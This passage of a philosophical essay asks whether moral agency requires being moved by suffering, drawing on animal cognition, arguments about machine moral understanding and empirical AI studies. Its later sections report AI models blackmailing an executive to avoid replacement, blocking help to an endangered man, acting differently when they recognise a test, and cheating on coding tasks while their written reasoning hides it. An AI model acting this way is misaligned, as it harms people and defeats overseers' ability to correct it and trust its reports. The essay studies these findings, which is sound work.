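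Rowlands bases his argument on what emotions are about. If a dog is distressed because another dog is hurt, its distress is directed at the other dog's injury and is appropriate only if the injury is bad. The dog doesn't have to think "suffering is bad" for this to be true, just as a rabbit doesn't need a concept of danger to be frightened of a fox. If the dog's concern is reliably a response to suffering and leads it to help, Rowlands says, then the dog acts for a moral reason, whether or not it can think about that reason.

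Kantians object that an animal that can't step back from its feelings does whatever its strongest impulse makes it do, and so can't act for a reason in the sense that matters to morality. Rowlands replies that stepping back doesn't guarantee control. A woman may reflect on whether to help a stranger, but her upbringing or mood may determine how she reflects, just as an impulse determines what a dog does. This is a good reply to the claim that reflection gives people a special freedom that animals lack, but a weaker reply to the claim that people can answer for their decisions because, unlike dogs, they can understand a criticism and change their minds.

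Simoneau-Gilbert thinks that Rowlands distinguishes too sharply between moral subjects and moral agents. She treats moral agency as a matter of degree and separates it from responsibility, so she counts many of his moral subjects as limited agents. On her view, even catching another's distress can give an animal access to the fact that the other's suffering is bad. An animal that can also tell when someone causes suffering on purpose has access to part of what makes that wrong. She takes anger between animals as a sign that they expect others not to hurt them deliberately, and thinks that people may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible.

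Her first step is the most doubtful. A passer-by who catches the drowning man's panic and runs away feels something bad, but he treats it as his own trouble. An animal that only catches distress may be doing the same. The argument works better for animals that approach the one in trouble and do something useful, as the rats and mice did.

If a moral agent must be able to answer for what it does, as Semler's definition requires, then being moved is not sufficient. An animal that frees its companion out of concern would meet the first half of the definition, because it acts for moral reasons, but it couldn't answer for what it did. A young child who offers her teddy bear to someone crying is in much the same position, though she will normally grow out of it. Rowlands's category also suggests how such animals differ from Dan. A helpful rat may be moved by another's trouble but can't be called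 to account for how it responds. Dan could be called to account and could even give the expected answers, but it is doubtful whether anyone's suffering was ever his reason for doing anything.

### How the evidence bears on the four readings

| Reading | Evidence that bears on it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood, and Blair's account of how children learn | Some support, but from very few people |
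| Motivational | Conscientious autistic people, indifferent psychopathic people, and helpful animals | Concern probably moves some animals as well as people, but nobody has shown that only concern can |
| Epistemic | Judgments about fear, and about pain by people who can't feel it | Being moved helps people notice what matters when rules and obvious signs are missing |
| Constitutive | Judgments about new cases, if both sides accept them as a test | Unsettled |

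The constitutive claim is the hardest to test because good and bad performance can each be explained in two ways. Suppose someone found a man like Dan, confirmed that nobody's suffering had moved him even in childhood, and asked him to judge hundreds of unfamiliar cases. If he did badly, a critic could say that he had the concepts but took no interest in applying them. If he did as well as everyone else, a defender could say that he was following a very good set of rules without having the concepts. No study has yet tested anyone like this, and studies of psychopathy can't replace such a test because most of their participants had probably been moved by somebody.

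## Whether a machine that is not moved could understand moral claims

Dan felt nothing at his best friend's funeral, but he had presumably felt hunger, boredom and pain before. A machine without consciousness would never have felt anything, so it is a purer test of whether a moral agent must be able to be moved. Suppose a rescue robot with no conscious experience patrols the river. It detects the drowning man and throws him the lifebuoy. When someone asks why, it answers that he would have died, and that nobody should let a stranger drown when helping takes so little effort.

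The robot raises three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether it has moral concepts, so that it grasps what "wrong" means. The second is whether it acted for a moral reason or only did what its makers built it to do. The third is whether its words carry moral authority, the weight that some people's moral words have because of who they are and how they have lived. A bright thirteen-year-old has moral concepts and acts for moral reasons, but he has little moral authority, so few people would ask him whether to end their marriage.

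### Having moral concepts

In 2016 the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued that nobody can fully grasp the meaning of "morally wrong" without moral emotions. Semler discusses Rodogno's comparison of such a person to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about color that sighted people draw, but according to Rodogno she would not grasp those that depend on what colors look like, such as the connection between certain colors and feeling calm.

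Semler replies that this asks too much. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people and study what happens in their brains. She might guess that red suggests anger, because people associate it with fire and blood. She lacks part of the concept, but nobody has every part of any concept. Similarly, a machine could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes their behavior, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks the machine would then know enough to work out its obligations, even though it would not know what pain feels like.

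Having a concept is less demanding than understanding why something is wrong, since someone could apply moral words correctly by consulting a rulebook. For understanding, Semler borrows six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Take the claim that it would be cruel to give away a dead child's toys without asking her mother. Someone who understands why can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is cruel;
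2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that it is cruel from the facts that make it so;
4. draw the right conclusion from similar facts in a similar case, such as throwing out a widower's letters;
5. give the right explanation when told that it is cruel;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness, because all of them are abilities to reason and apply concepts. The man who borrows his moral knowledge from others seemed to lack them, since he did not see the cruelty until somebody told him. A machine with all six abilities might have learned everything from the writings of people who had been moved, but it would no longer need their verdicts to make its own judgments.

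Véliz doubts that a machine that is not moved by suffering could understand moral claims. A programmer might tell it never to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not making them suffer, but it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but another unforeseen case would soon arise, and Véliz concludes that the machine would be following substitutes for morality. This argument is good against long lists of rules but weaker against machines that learn from examples, and it rests on a prediction that experiments could refute.

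Véliz's other argument applies even to a moral zombie, which would handle unfamiliar cases as a human being does. She argues that it does not understand what it does when it hurts someone, because it has never felt pain. She does not require experience of every kind of pain, and accepts that someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labor.

The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether using a concept well in new cases is all there is to having it. Semler thinks such use is enough for moral agency and points out that a zombie would use moral concepts just as we do. But this will persuade only those who already think such use is enough.

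Semler's other examples are more helpful. Mel has sometimes been sad, but cannot claim on that basis to understand depression. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine its suffering. Semler also cites Dror's point that someone outside an oppressed group may not know exactly how an injury feels to its members, but that what matters is that it hurt them, and perhaps how much. These examples show that we can understand someone without having had the same experience, but not that we could do so with no experience at all. Mel has been unhappy, and the people who worry about octopuses have been in pain, so they can think of the octopus's suffering as bad in the way their own pain was. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is somewhat speculative.

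If asked why pain is bad, the robot could say that people want pain to stop and that frustrating such a wish is usually wrong. A human can also remember a toothache, while the robot has only other people's reports of pain. But if the robot judged every new case as well as people do, this gap would not affect its judgments. The gap might matter more to whether anyone's pain could be the robot's reason for acting.

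### Acting for moral reasons

Véliz imagines a robot that sees a woman struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. In her view, the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. A moral reason has to matter to the agent. For a machine that feels nothing, Véliz says, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

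Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a killer robot cannot think about what it has done and become a pacifist. These examples are about machines that cannot reconsider their goals. That is a separate problem from lacking feeling, because a machine without consciousness might be able to reconsider its goals and a conscious creature might be unable to. Only the claim about mattering supports her view that a moral agent must be sentient.

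Semler holds that acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions, none of which has to feel like anything. Thea, for example, can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without that desire feeling like anything to her. Semler defends a similar view of responding to moral reasons. The river robot would have to notice that the man was in danger, treat this as a reason to throw the lifebuoy, and act differently if the reasons changed, for instance if he turned out to be a diver practicing an escape. It would act for a moral reason if it believed that helping strangers was right, wanted to do what was right, and helped because of that belief and desire.

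Semler answers the objection about empathy by saying that cognitive empathy could give a machine all the morally relevant information it needed. The evidence from psychopathy does not refute this, because psychopathic people may be moral agents who behave badly, or their trouble may come from poor reasoning. But Véliz could accept that the machine has this information and still doubt that it cares.

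On motivation, Semler argues that if people could act morally only because of their feelings, they would always be seeking their own pleasure, a view most philosophers reject. But compassion, as Schopenhauer described it, is a feeling that aims at another person's good. Even if people can aim at something other than their own pleasure, it doesn't follow that they could do so while feeling nothing. Semler also appeals to Kantians, but Kant himself thought that every moral agent must have moral feeling.

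Her better reply is that a machine could simply desire that others be well off. It might even have more such desires than desires for itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, the robot can desire the man's survival, and it would then resemble the dutiful helper. But the helper could drown too, and she knows what it is to be afraid. By Levinas's standard, the robot has nothing to give, because it can never go hungry.

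In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) try to tell whether an agent acts from a principle or merely complies with it, without looking for a feeling. They begin with the philosopher John Rawls, who based full membership in a democratic society on two capacities he called moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could have both powers without being sentient, and that it would then be a person with claims on other citizens, though not necessarily the same claims humans have. They do not think current systems have these powers, or that future systems will develop them unless designed to.

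Rawls wanted citizens who would keep to fair terms even when cheating would pay. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that what matters is how reliably people keep to these terms as circumstances change, whatever they feel. Researchers could place a machine in the majority in a simulated vote, then in the minority, and see whether it applied the same principles. They could also look inside it for signs that the principles were guiding its choices. Nobody can examine another person's motives this closely, and Kant thought people cannot be certain even of their own motives.

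Reliability is too weak a test by itself. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, software can make a machine reliable by intercepting its plans and blocking the ones that break the rules. A man whose bodyguard restrains him every time he tries to hit someone is reliably peaceful, but he isn't acting from a principle. Evidence from inside the machine would be more convincing, because it could show whether the principle was guiding the choice or only blocking the alternatives.

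Critics can also object that a machine that feels nothing could have no good of its own to pursue, because nothing could go well or badly for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy, which shows that a person's idea of a good life need not be about feelings. But the artist can still suffer, so her case doesn't show that life can go well for a being without feelings. Whether it can depends on which theory of well-being is correct. On some theories, knowledge or achievement is good for someone however it feels.

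Rawls deliberately avoided such disputes because he wanted an account of citizens that people could share even if they disagreed about minds and souls. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore have a serious argument against making sentience a legal condition of equal standing, but it does not settle whether Véliz or Semler is right about what it takes to act for a moral reason.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a less demanding view in 2004, which they called "mind-less morality". As Véliz reports it, an agent is morally accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and only responsibility requires the right intentional states. So the river robot would be accountable for the rescue even if it had no mind. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. Much of this dispute is about words. Tracing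 harm to its source is useful, but being the source is not enough for moral agency in the sense used here.

Véliz also worries that people will blame machines to protect themselves. Some American for-profit colleges used algorithms to find people in poor neighborhoods who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans, and sold them expensive degrees of little value. If people blame the algorithm, those who designed and used it may escape responsibility. This is a strong reason to keep holding them responsible, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine could be a moral agent, since a general can be to blame for an order even if the soldier who carried it out is also to blame.

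### Sparrow on authority and remorse

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, begins with what moral problems are like for the people who face them. In his main example, Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, he will most likely live another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who has spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, though in private he has often favored his family. He left no instructions, so his only child, Adam, must decide.

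Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend recommends an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise. Its makers trained it on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behavior shallow. Nobody would say that about a man who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or who trusts a good mechanic about a noise in his engine. Sparrow explains the difference, and what follows for machines, roughly as follows:

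1. A moral problem belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation, but if Adam comes to feel remorse, it will be about his own decision, whoever advised him.
2. Moral advice gets some of its weight from the adviser's life. The same words can be profound from someone wise and banal on a tea towel.
3. A machine has no such life behind its words, and no face or body that would let people tell a wise machine from a foolish one. It therefore has no moral authority.
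4. A machine could have a moral problem of its own only if it made sense to say that it felt remorse, so that guilt could blight its life or forgiveness transform it.
5. This makes sense only if people can distinguish real remorse from false, which would take a body and face about as expressive as a human being's.

Sparrow concludes that machines cannot be ethical for the foreseeable future, and that their designers or users are responsible for what the machines do. He does not think ethics is a matter of opinion; if it were, Adam would have no reason to feel torn.

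The example shows less about machines than it seems to, because Adam would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists, followed the majority and slept just as soundly. Gogoshin (2023) changes the story to show this in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and running out of time, and he realizes that Hal knows him and his father's values better than anyone else does. He asks Hal what he should do in light of those values, knowing that he will have to live with the decision. Gogoshin expects readers not to criticize Adam.

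That seems right, but Hal mostly tells Adam what Adam cares about, which is closer to information than to moral advice, and Sparrow already allows people to seek information. Gogoshin's point about the tea towel is stronger. Someone might read a message on one, think it over and decide to live by it, so a moral claim can deserve attention even if nobody with authority makes it.

Gogoshin also observes that most wrongdoing comes from weakness, selfishness and inattention rather than from not knowing what is right. A machine might follow its own advice more faithfully than a person would, and Gogoshin sees no reason to rule out a future machine like Hal as a moral agent. But Gogoshin admits that Hal does not necessarily have any values of its own. Until it does, following its own advice would mean acting on Adam's values or someone else's.

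Sparrow is most convincing about authority. A woman who had to decide whether to end her father's treatment can tell Adam what it has been like to live with her choice. A machine could collect many such accounts but could not add one of its own. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, partly agrees. She says that a lack of consciousness would keep even an artificial moral agent from playing certain roles in the moral community, and advising Adam might be one of them. She also argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. She disagrees with Sparrow about what machines could become.

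### Does remorse need a face?

Sparrow's argument for requiring an expressive body has a gap. He says that no amount of output from a machine could remove our uncertainty about whether the output matched the machine's internal state, and that this uncertainty eventually destroys the distinction between true and false remorse. With people, he says, we see emotions in their faces and usually have no reason to doubt them. But a robot's tears would also be output, and an engineered face might make people less inclined to doubt the robot without giving them better grounds to believe it.

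People can also recognize remorse without seeing it in a face. If the driver who killed the cyclist cries in court, her tears are weaker evidence than what she does over the next few years. A man with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can move little except his eyes, could feel remorse and express it letter by letter. Sparrow might answer that people understand this man because they know the kind of life he has led. That is a good answer, but it makes a shared life the requirement and the face one way to learn about that life.

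Sparrow also draws conclusions about what a machine could be from what people could be justified in saying about it. Torrance, as a realist, would object that a machine might feel remorse even if nobody could tell. Sparrow adds that if a machine came to live alongside people and seemed as real to them as other persons do, it might be unclear whether it was a machine at all. His claim that machines cannot be moral then risks becoming true by definition.

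His earlier "Turing Triage Test" (2004) concerns whether a machine could be a moral patient. In the imagined case, a hospital loses power and someone must choose between keeping a patient alive and keeping an intelligent machine running. The machine would have the standing of a person if this were the same kind of dilemma as choosing between two human patients. If Semler is right, a machine could fail this test and still be a moral agent, because an agent without consciousness might have no interests that switching it off would harm.

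Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers a way to keep Sparrow's idea that people stand behind their words without requiring the speaker to have a face. Fenoglio draws on Robert Brandom's view that someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and hold them to. When a chatbot makes a false claim, people correct it and people bear the consequences. Fenoglio thinks that making the chatbot more capable would not change this, because it would still lack a position in a practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position. Those institutions would have to find something for the machine to lose. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theater, since it does not value its freedom.

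### Answering a machine

In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked for about two hours with a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney. He asked it to describe its "shadow self", the part of a person that hides their darkest traits. Later it asked him to change the subject, and when he kept asking these questions, it told him to stop and respect its boundaries. If a colleague had said this, Roose would have had a clear reason to stop.

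In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He also imagined an interrogator asking a machine about a sonnet it had written, and whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that people mean a typical one. Turing thought that even someone who believed thinking requires consciousness would be reluctant to dismiss such answers if the machine could keep them up.

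Turing's conversational test is a test of whether a machine can use words well in new cases, which is the ability Semler cares about. It is less useful for judging a plea. Sydney may have used the word "stop" correctly, but Roose also needed to know whether anything was happening to Sydney that ought to stop.

Cavell imagines such a plea in *The Claim of Reason*. He visits a craftsman who keeps a lifelike automaton in his garden and cuts it open to show how it works. One day it fights off the knife and cries that it hurts. The craftsman boasts that he built in the struggle and the words. Cavell replies that the craftsman has built in too much and has given it a soul. In another version, Cavell goes along with the craftsman and trains himself to think that the automaton has only "feelings", in quotation marks, much as M thought of the Vietnamese mothers' grief. Then the craftsman cuts Cavell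 open and finds clockwork inside him too.

The story is a good warning against using quotation marks to avoid a question. It applies less directly to Sydney, which had no body for a knife to injure. Roose had also invited Sydney to imagine a self that hid its darkest traits. A system trained on human writing can produce a resentful character on request, as a novelist can. Sydney's words were therefore weaker evidence of distress than the automaton's struggle, though they did not show that Sydney felt nothing.

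How to respond to a machine's claim also depends on what the claim is about. If the river robot calls out that a man is drowning, a passer-by only needs to know that it is usually right. If a machine tells Adam to let his father die, he can consider its reasons, but it has no experience of such a choice. And if the robot says that it is in pain, its skill with the word "pain" is not enough evidence, because a machine that had learned from people's writing could use the word well whether or not it felt anything.

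## How current AI systems respond to suffering and danger

Many people now describe their troubles to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers can study what a model writes to someone in distress, what it does when someone is in danger, and the internal states that shape both. None of the methods in the studies described here detects whether the model feels anything.

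In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent language, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that making models better at conversation might only strengthen the illusion.

Philosophers also interpret these results differently. On the responsive view, which Gaita and others defend, only something that can be moved by another's suffering can be a moral agent. Functionalists define mental states by the role they play, so they would count a machine as moved if something in it registered a person's suffering and led it to help, as compassion does in people.

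### Words of comfort

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences and, for each one, compared a reply by OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reply by a person. In the third experiment, the human writers were volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion on average, and the volunteers' scored 3.47. When participants knew which reply came from AI, its lead shrank from 0.83 points to 0.38.

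The comparison probably favored GPT-4. It included only five volunteers, and they were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and silence matter. The participants were also judging replies to someone else's troubles.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the replies. Across the studies, people found a reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, if they thought it came from a human. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person. Participants who suspected that the human had used AI also found the reply less empathic.

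People's choices between human and AI empathy differ from their ratings. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between a reply from a human and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first three studies, they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher, even for making them feel cared for. The gap in ratings was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 when crisis responders and other people with a proven talent for empathy wrote them. Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

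A defender of the responsive view can say that comforting words are a sign that somebody cares. They lose part of their point if nobody does, so it is reasonable to value the same sentence less when it comes from a machine. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes one user of a stress-management chatbot who complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another user knew it was a bot but felt that it was "trying to be understanding".

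A functionalist can reply that the label's effect depends on what readers believe about the writer, not on what the writer is like. But the high ratings are also weak evidence of compassion, because they show only that GPT-4 writes comforting replies well, which a skilled swindler could also do. To find out whether anything in the model plays the role of compassion, she would need to know what process produced the replies and what else that process leads the model to do.

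### Users at risk of suicide

If a user is in danger, a chatbot needs to notice this and direct the person to help. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a 2026 review, describes a 2025 test by McBain and colleagues based on 24 hypothetical scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Three models rated how appropriate various replies were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts on suicide. Lower scores are better, because they mean closer agreement with the experts:

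| Model | Score | Comparable human group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | Better than trained mental health professionals |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | Counselors with master's degrees |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | School staff without training |

All three models tended to rate replies as more appropriate than the experts did. The test also measures how models judge replies, not how they reply themselves. Like the psychopathic offenders who could pick out moral wrongs from a list, a model might recognize a good reply but not give one in a real conversation.

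Tests of how chatbots behave have given more worrying results. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025, reports that ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about the lethality of suicide methods. It also cites a study by Pichowicz and colleagues in which about 48 percent of commercial chatbot apps entirely failed to direct suicidal users to emergency services. General-purpose chatbots had particular trouble judging intermediate risk. Chatbots designed for clinical use did better, and the review concludes that careful clinical design matters more than the underlying technology.

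On the responsive view, chatbots' trouble with intermediate risk is what we would expect from systems that have learned which phrases signal an emergency but aren't concerned about the user. A worried friend might notice something was wrong before hearing any of those phrases. A functionalist can reply that many people who care deeply also miss the signs, and that the untrained school staff did no better than Gemini. If better design improves a chatbot's conduct, good conduct in a crisis may not require feeling.

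Functionalists are probably right about conduct, but this doesn't show that a chatbot is itself moved by a user's suffering. If its designers add a rule that sends suicidal users to a crisis line, the concern behind the rule may belong entirely to the designers.

Most of these tests also look at single replies. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in April 2026, argues that danger can build up over days or weeks. A minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis even though no single message looks unsafe. The troubling material in the 2023 Bing conversation also came late. Test results may also depend on how researchers reach a model, since they can query it directly through a programming interface, while people at risk normally use an app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, a study from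 October 2026, compares the two and warns that chatbots' tendency to agree with users is especially risky when someone is suicidal.

A chatbot that does worse than a trained counselor may still be better than no help. *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 evaluation of how models handle mental health crises, notes that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. This shortage is a good reason to improve chatbots, but it isn't evidence about whether they can be moved by suffering.

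### A conflict between a goal and a person's life

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a study by Lynch and colleagues of how models behave when their goals conflict with what people want. The models acted as assistants in fictional companies, where they faced the threat of replacement or plans that conflicted with their instructions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that models from every developer in the study sometimes resorted to blackmail.

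In one scenario, which Lynch and colleagues acknowledged was contrived, a man who planned to replace the model was in mortal danger, and the model could prevent help from reaching him. Most of the models blocked help in at least some runs.

These models used the information that the man would die to pursue their goals. A defender of the responsive view would compare them to the man who walked past the river, except that there is no reason to think the models suppressed any pity. A functionalist should largely agree about these runs, because compassion normally counts against letting someone die, and nothing in the models did so strongly enough to change their actions. But she would add that people who can be moved by suffering have also let others die for a goal, so the runs don't show what a model is incapable of.

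But nobody was in danger in the simulation, which limits what either side can conclude. An actor who lets another character drown on stage isn't callous. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiments because the finished model so often recognized the scenario as a test that it didn't blackmail anyone. The finished model's good behavior in that scenario is weak evidence of how it would behave if it thought the situation was real. Bad behavior in a simulation may not carry over to real situations either.

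### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector, a pattern of activity characteristic of an emotion such as fear. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared in conversations, or artificially strengthen or weaken it, which researchers call steering.

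In one test, a user writes that he feels great after taking a painkiller and wants help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose in his message from a safe one to a life-threatening one, the "terrified" vector became more active. The user says he feels great in both versions, so the model wasn't just copying his mood. In this respect, its response resembles the alarm of Mencius's onlooker, who is afraid for a child who may not be afraid.

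The vectors also affect what the model does. In one blackmail scenario, the model learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often it blackmailed him:

| Change to the model's internal activity | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
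| Less "calm" | 66% |

Weakening the "nervous" vector also made the model blackmail more often, and its written reasoning contained fewer moral reservations. This loosely resembles the idea that people without anxiety or guilt find it easier to do wrong, though the researchers changed the vector in only one model.

Strengthening the "loving" vector made the model's response worse in at least one case. A user wrote that his paintings predicted disasters and that he was now scared to paint them. The unaltered model politely disagreed and suggested that he talk to someone about his anxiety. With the vector strengthened, the model told him that his paintings were a profound gift. Bloom and Prinz could cite this as an example of their complaint that warmth towards one person can distort judgment, here in a machine. It also helps explain why a reply that readers find compassionate may be bad for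 the person who receives it.

A model's words may not reveal these states. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made it cheat far more often, but its written reasoning showed no clear signs of desperation.

These experiments give functionalists their best evidence so far. They revealed states that respond to what a situation means and influence conduct roughly as the corresponding emotions do in people. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that their results don't show whether the model feels anything. Consciousness indicators address that question more directly.

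Defenders of the responsive view can point to several differences from human emotion. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the chatbot and any character in a story, so the "terrified" vector may work more like a novelist's grasp of fear than being afraid. The vectors also mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no such lasting state in the model. They concede that they could have missed one, and that a language model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation instead of carrying a mood forward.

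The desperation and calm in the blackmail experiments concern the chatbot's own predicament, whereas compassion concerns someone else's. To find something that plays the role of compassion, researchers would have to show that strengthening it makes a model help a person at some cost to the model's own goal, and that weakening it makes the model less likely to help. They could try this, since the list of 171 emotions includes "compassionate". A positive result would largely satisfy a functionalist, but Gaita would still ask whether the person's suffering mattered to the model.

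### Moral competence and correct answers

A model can give a good answer for a bad reason or for no reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose a model advises against giving away a dead child's toys without asking her mother. The model shows competence if it gives this advice because of the mother's grief and her right to be asked, but only performance if it would recommend asking the mother about anything that belonged to a child.

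The distinction matters in practice because a model that gives good answers for the wrong reasons may fail in an unfamiliar case. An article from UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant. Haas and colleagues also want evidence of competence before people trust a model's moral judgment or describe it in moral terms.

It is hard to get evidence that a model's moral answers rest on moral reasons. Moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context, including some that aren't moral. People around the world also disagree about morality, so a model that serves all of them can't be graded against a single set of correct answers. And because a model learns from human writing, it may reproduce a familiar moral argument that had no influence on its answer.

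Haas and colleagues therefore recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. In adversarial evaluations, testers try to show that apparent competence is an illusion. For example, they could change the mother's name, which shouldn't affect the advice, or add that she has asked her sister to clear the room, which should. In confirmatory evaluations, they look for positive evidence that the right considerations produced the answer. Steering experiments like those on Claude might provide some of this evidence if weakening a model's representation of the mother's grief changed its advice.

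In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar doubt that current evaluations measure the reasoning models need when they advise people or act on their own. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that testers rely too much on ready-made cases in which the morally important facts are obvious. They found that leading models generally did better than people with no training in ethics on standard cases, but several did worse than those people when the important facts were mixed with irrelevant details.

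This result gives some support to the epistemic claim that being moved shows people what matters. A person reading about a family moving house might pick out the one sentence about a frightened child because it troubles her. But the functionalist can say that these models were bad at picking out relevant facts, and that later ones may do better without feeling anything. Repeating the test on newer models would help decide between these explanations, as long as the models had not already seen the cases.

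A model that passed every test on the roadmap would have most of what Semler requires for moral understanding. Defenders of the responsive view might still be unpersuaded, because the roadmap defines competence without mentioning feeling. Dan, who felt nothing at his best friend's funeral, might pass the same tests, and anyone who thinks he lacks part of what makes someone a moral agent will say the same about the model.
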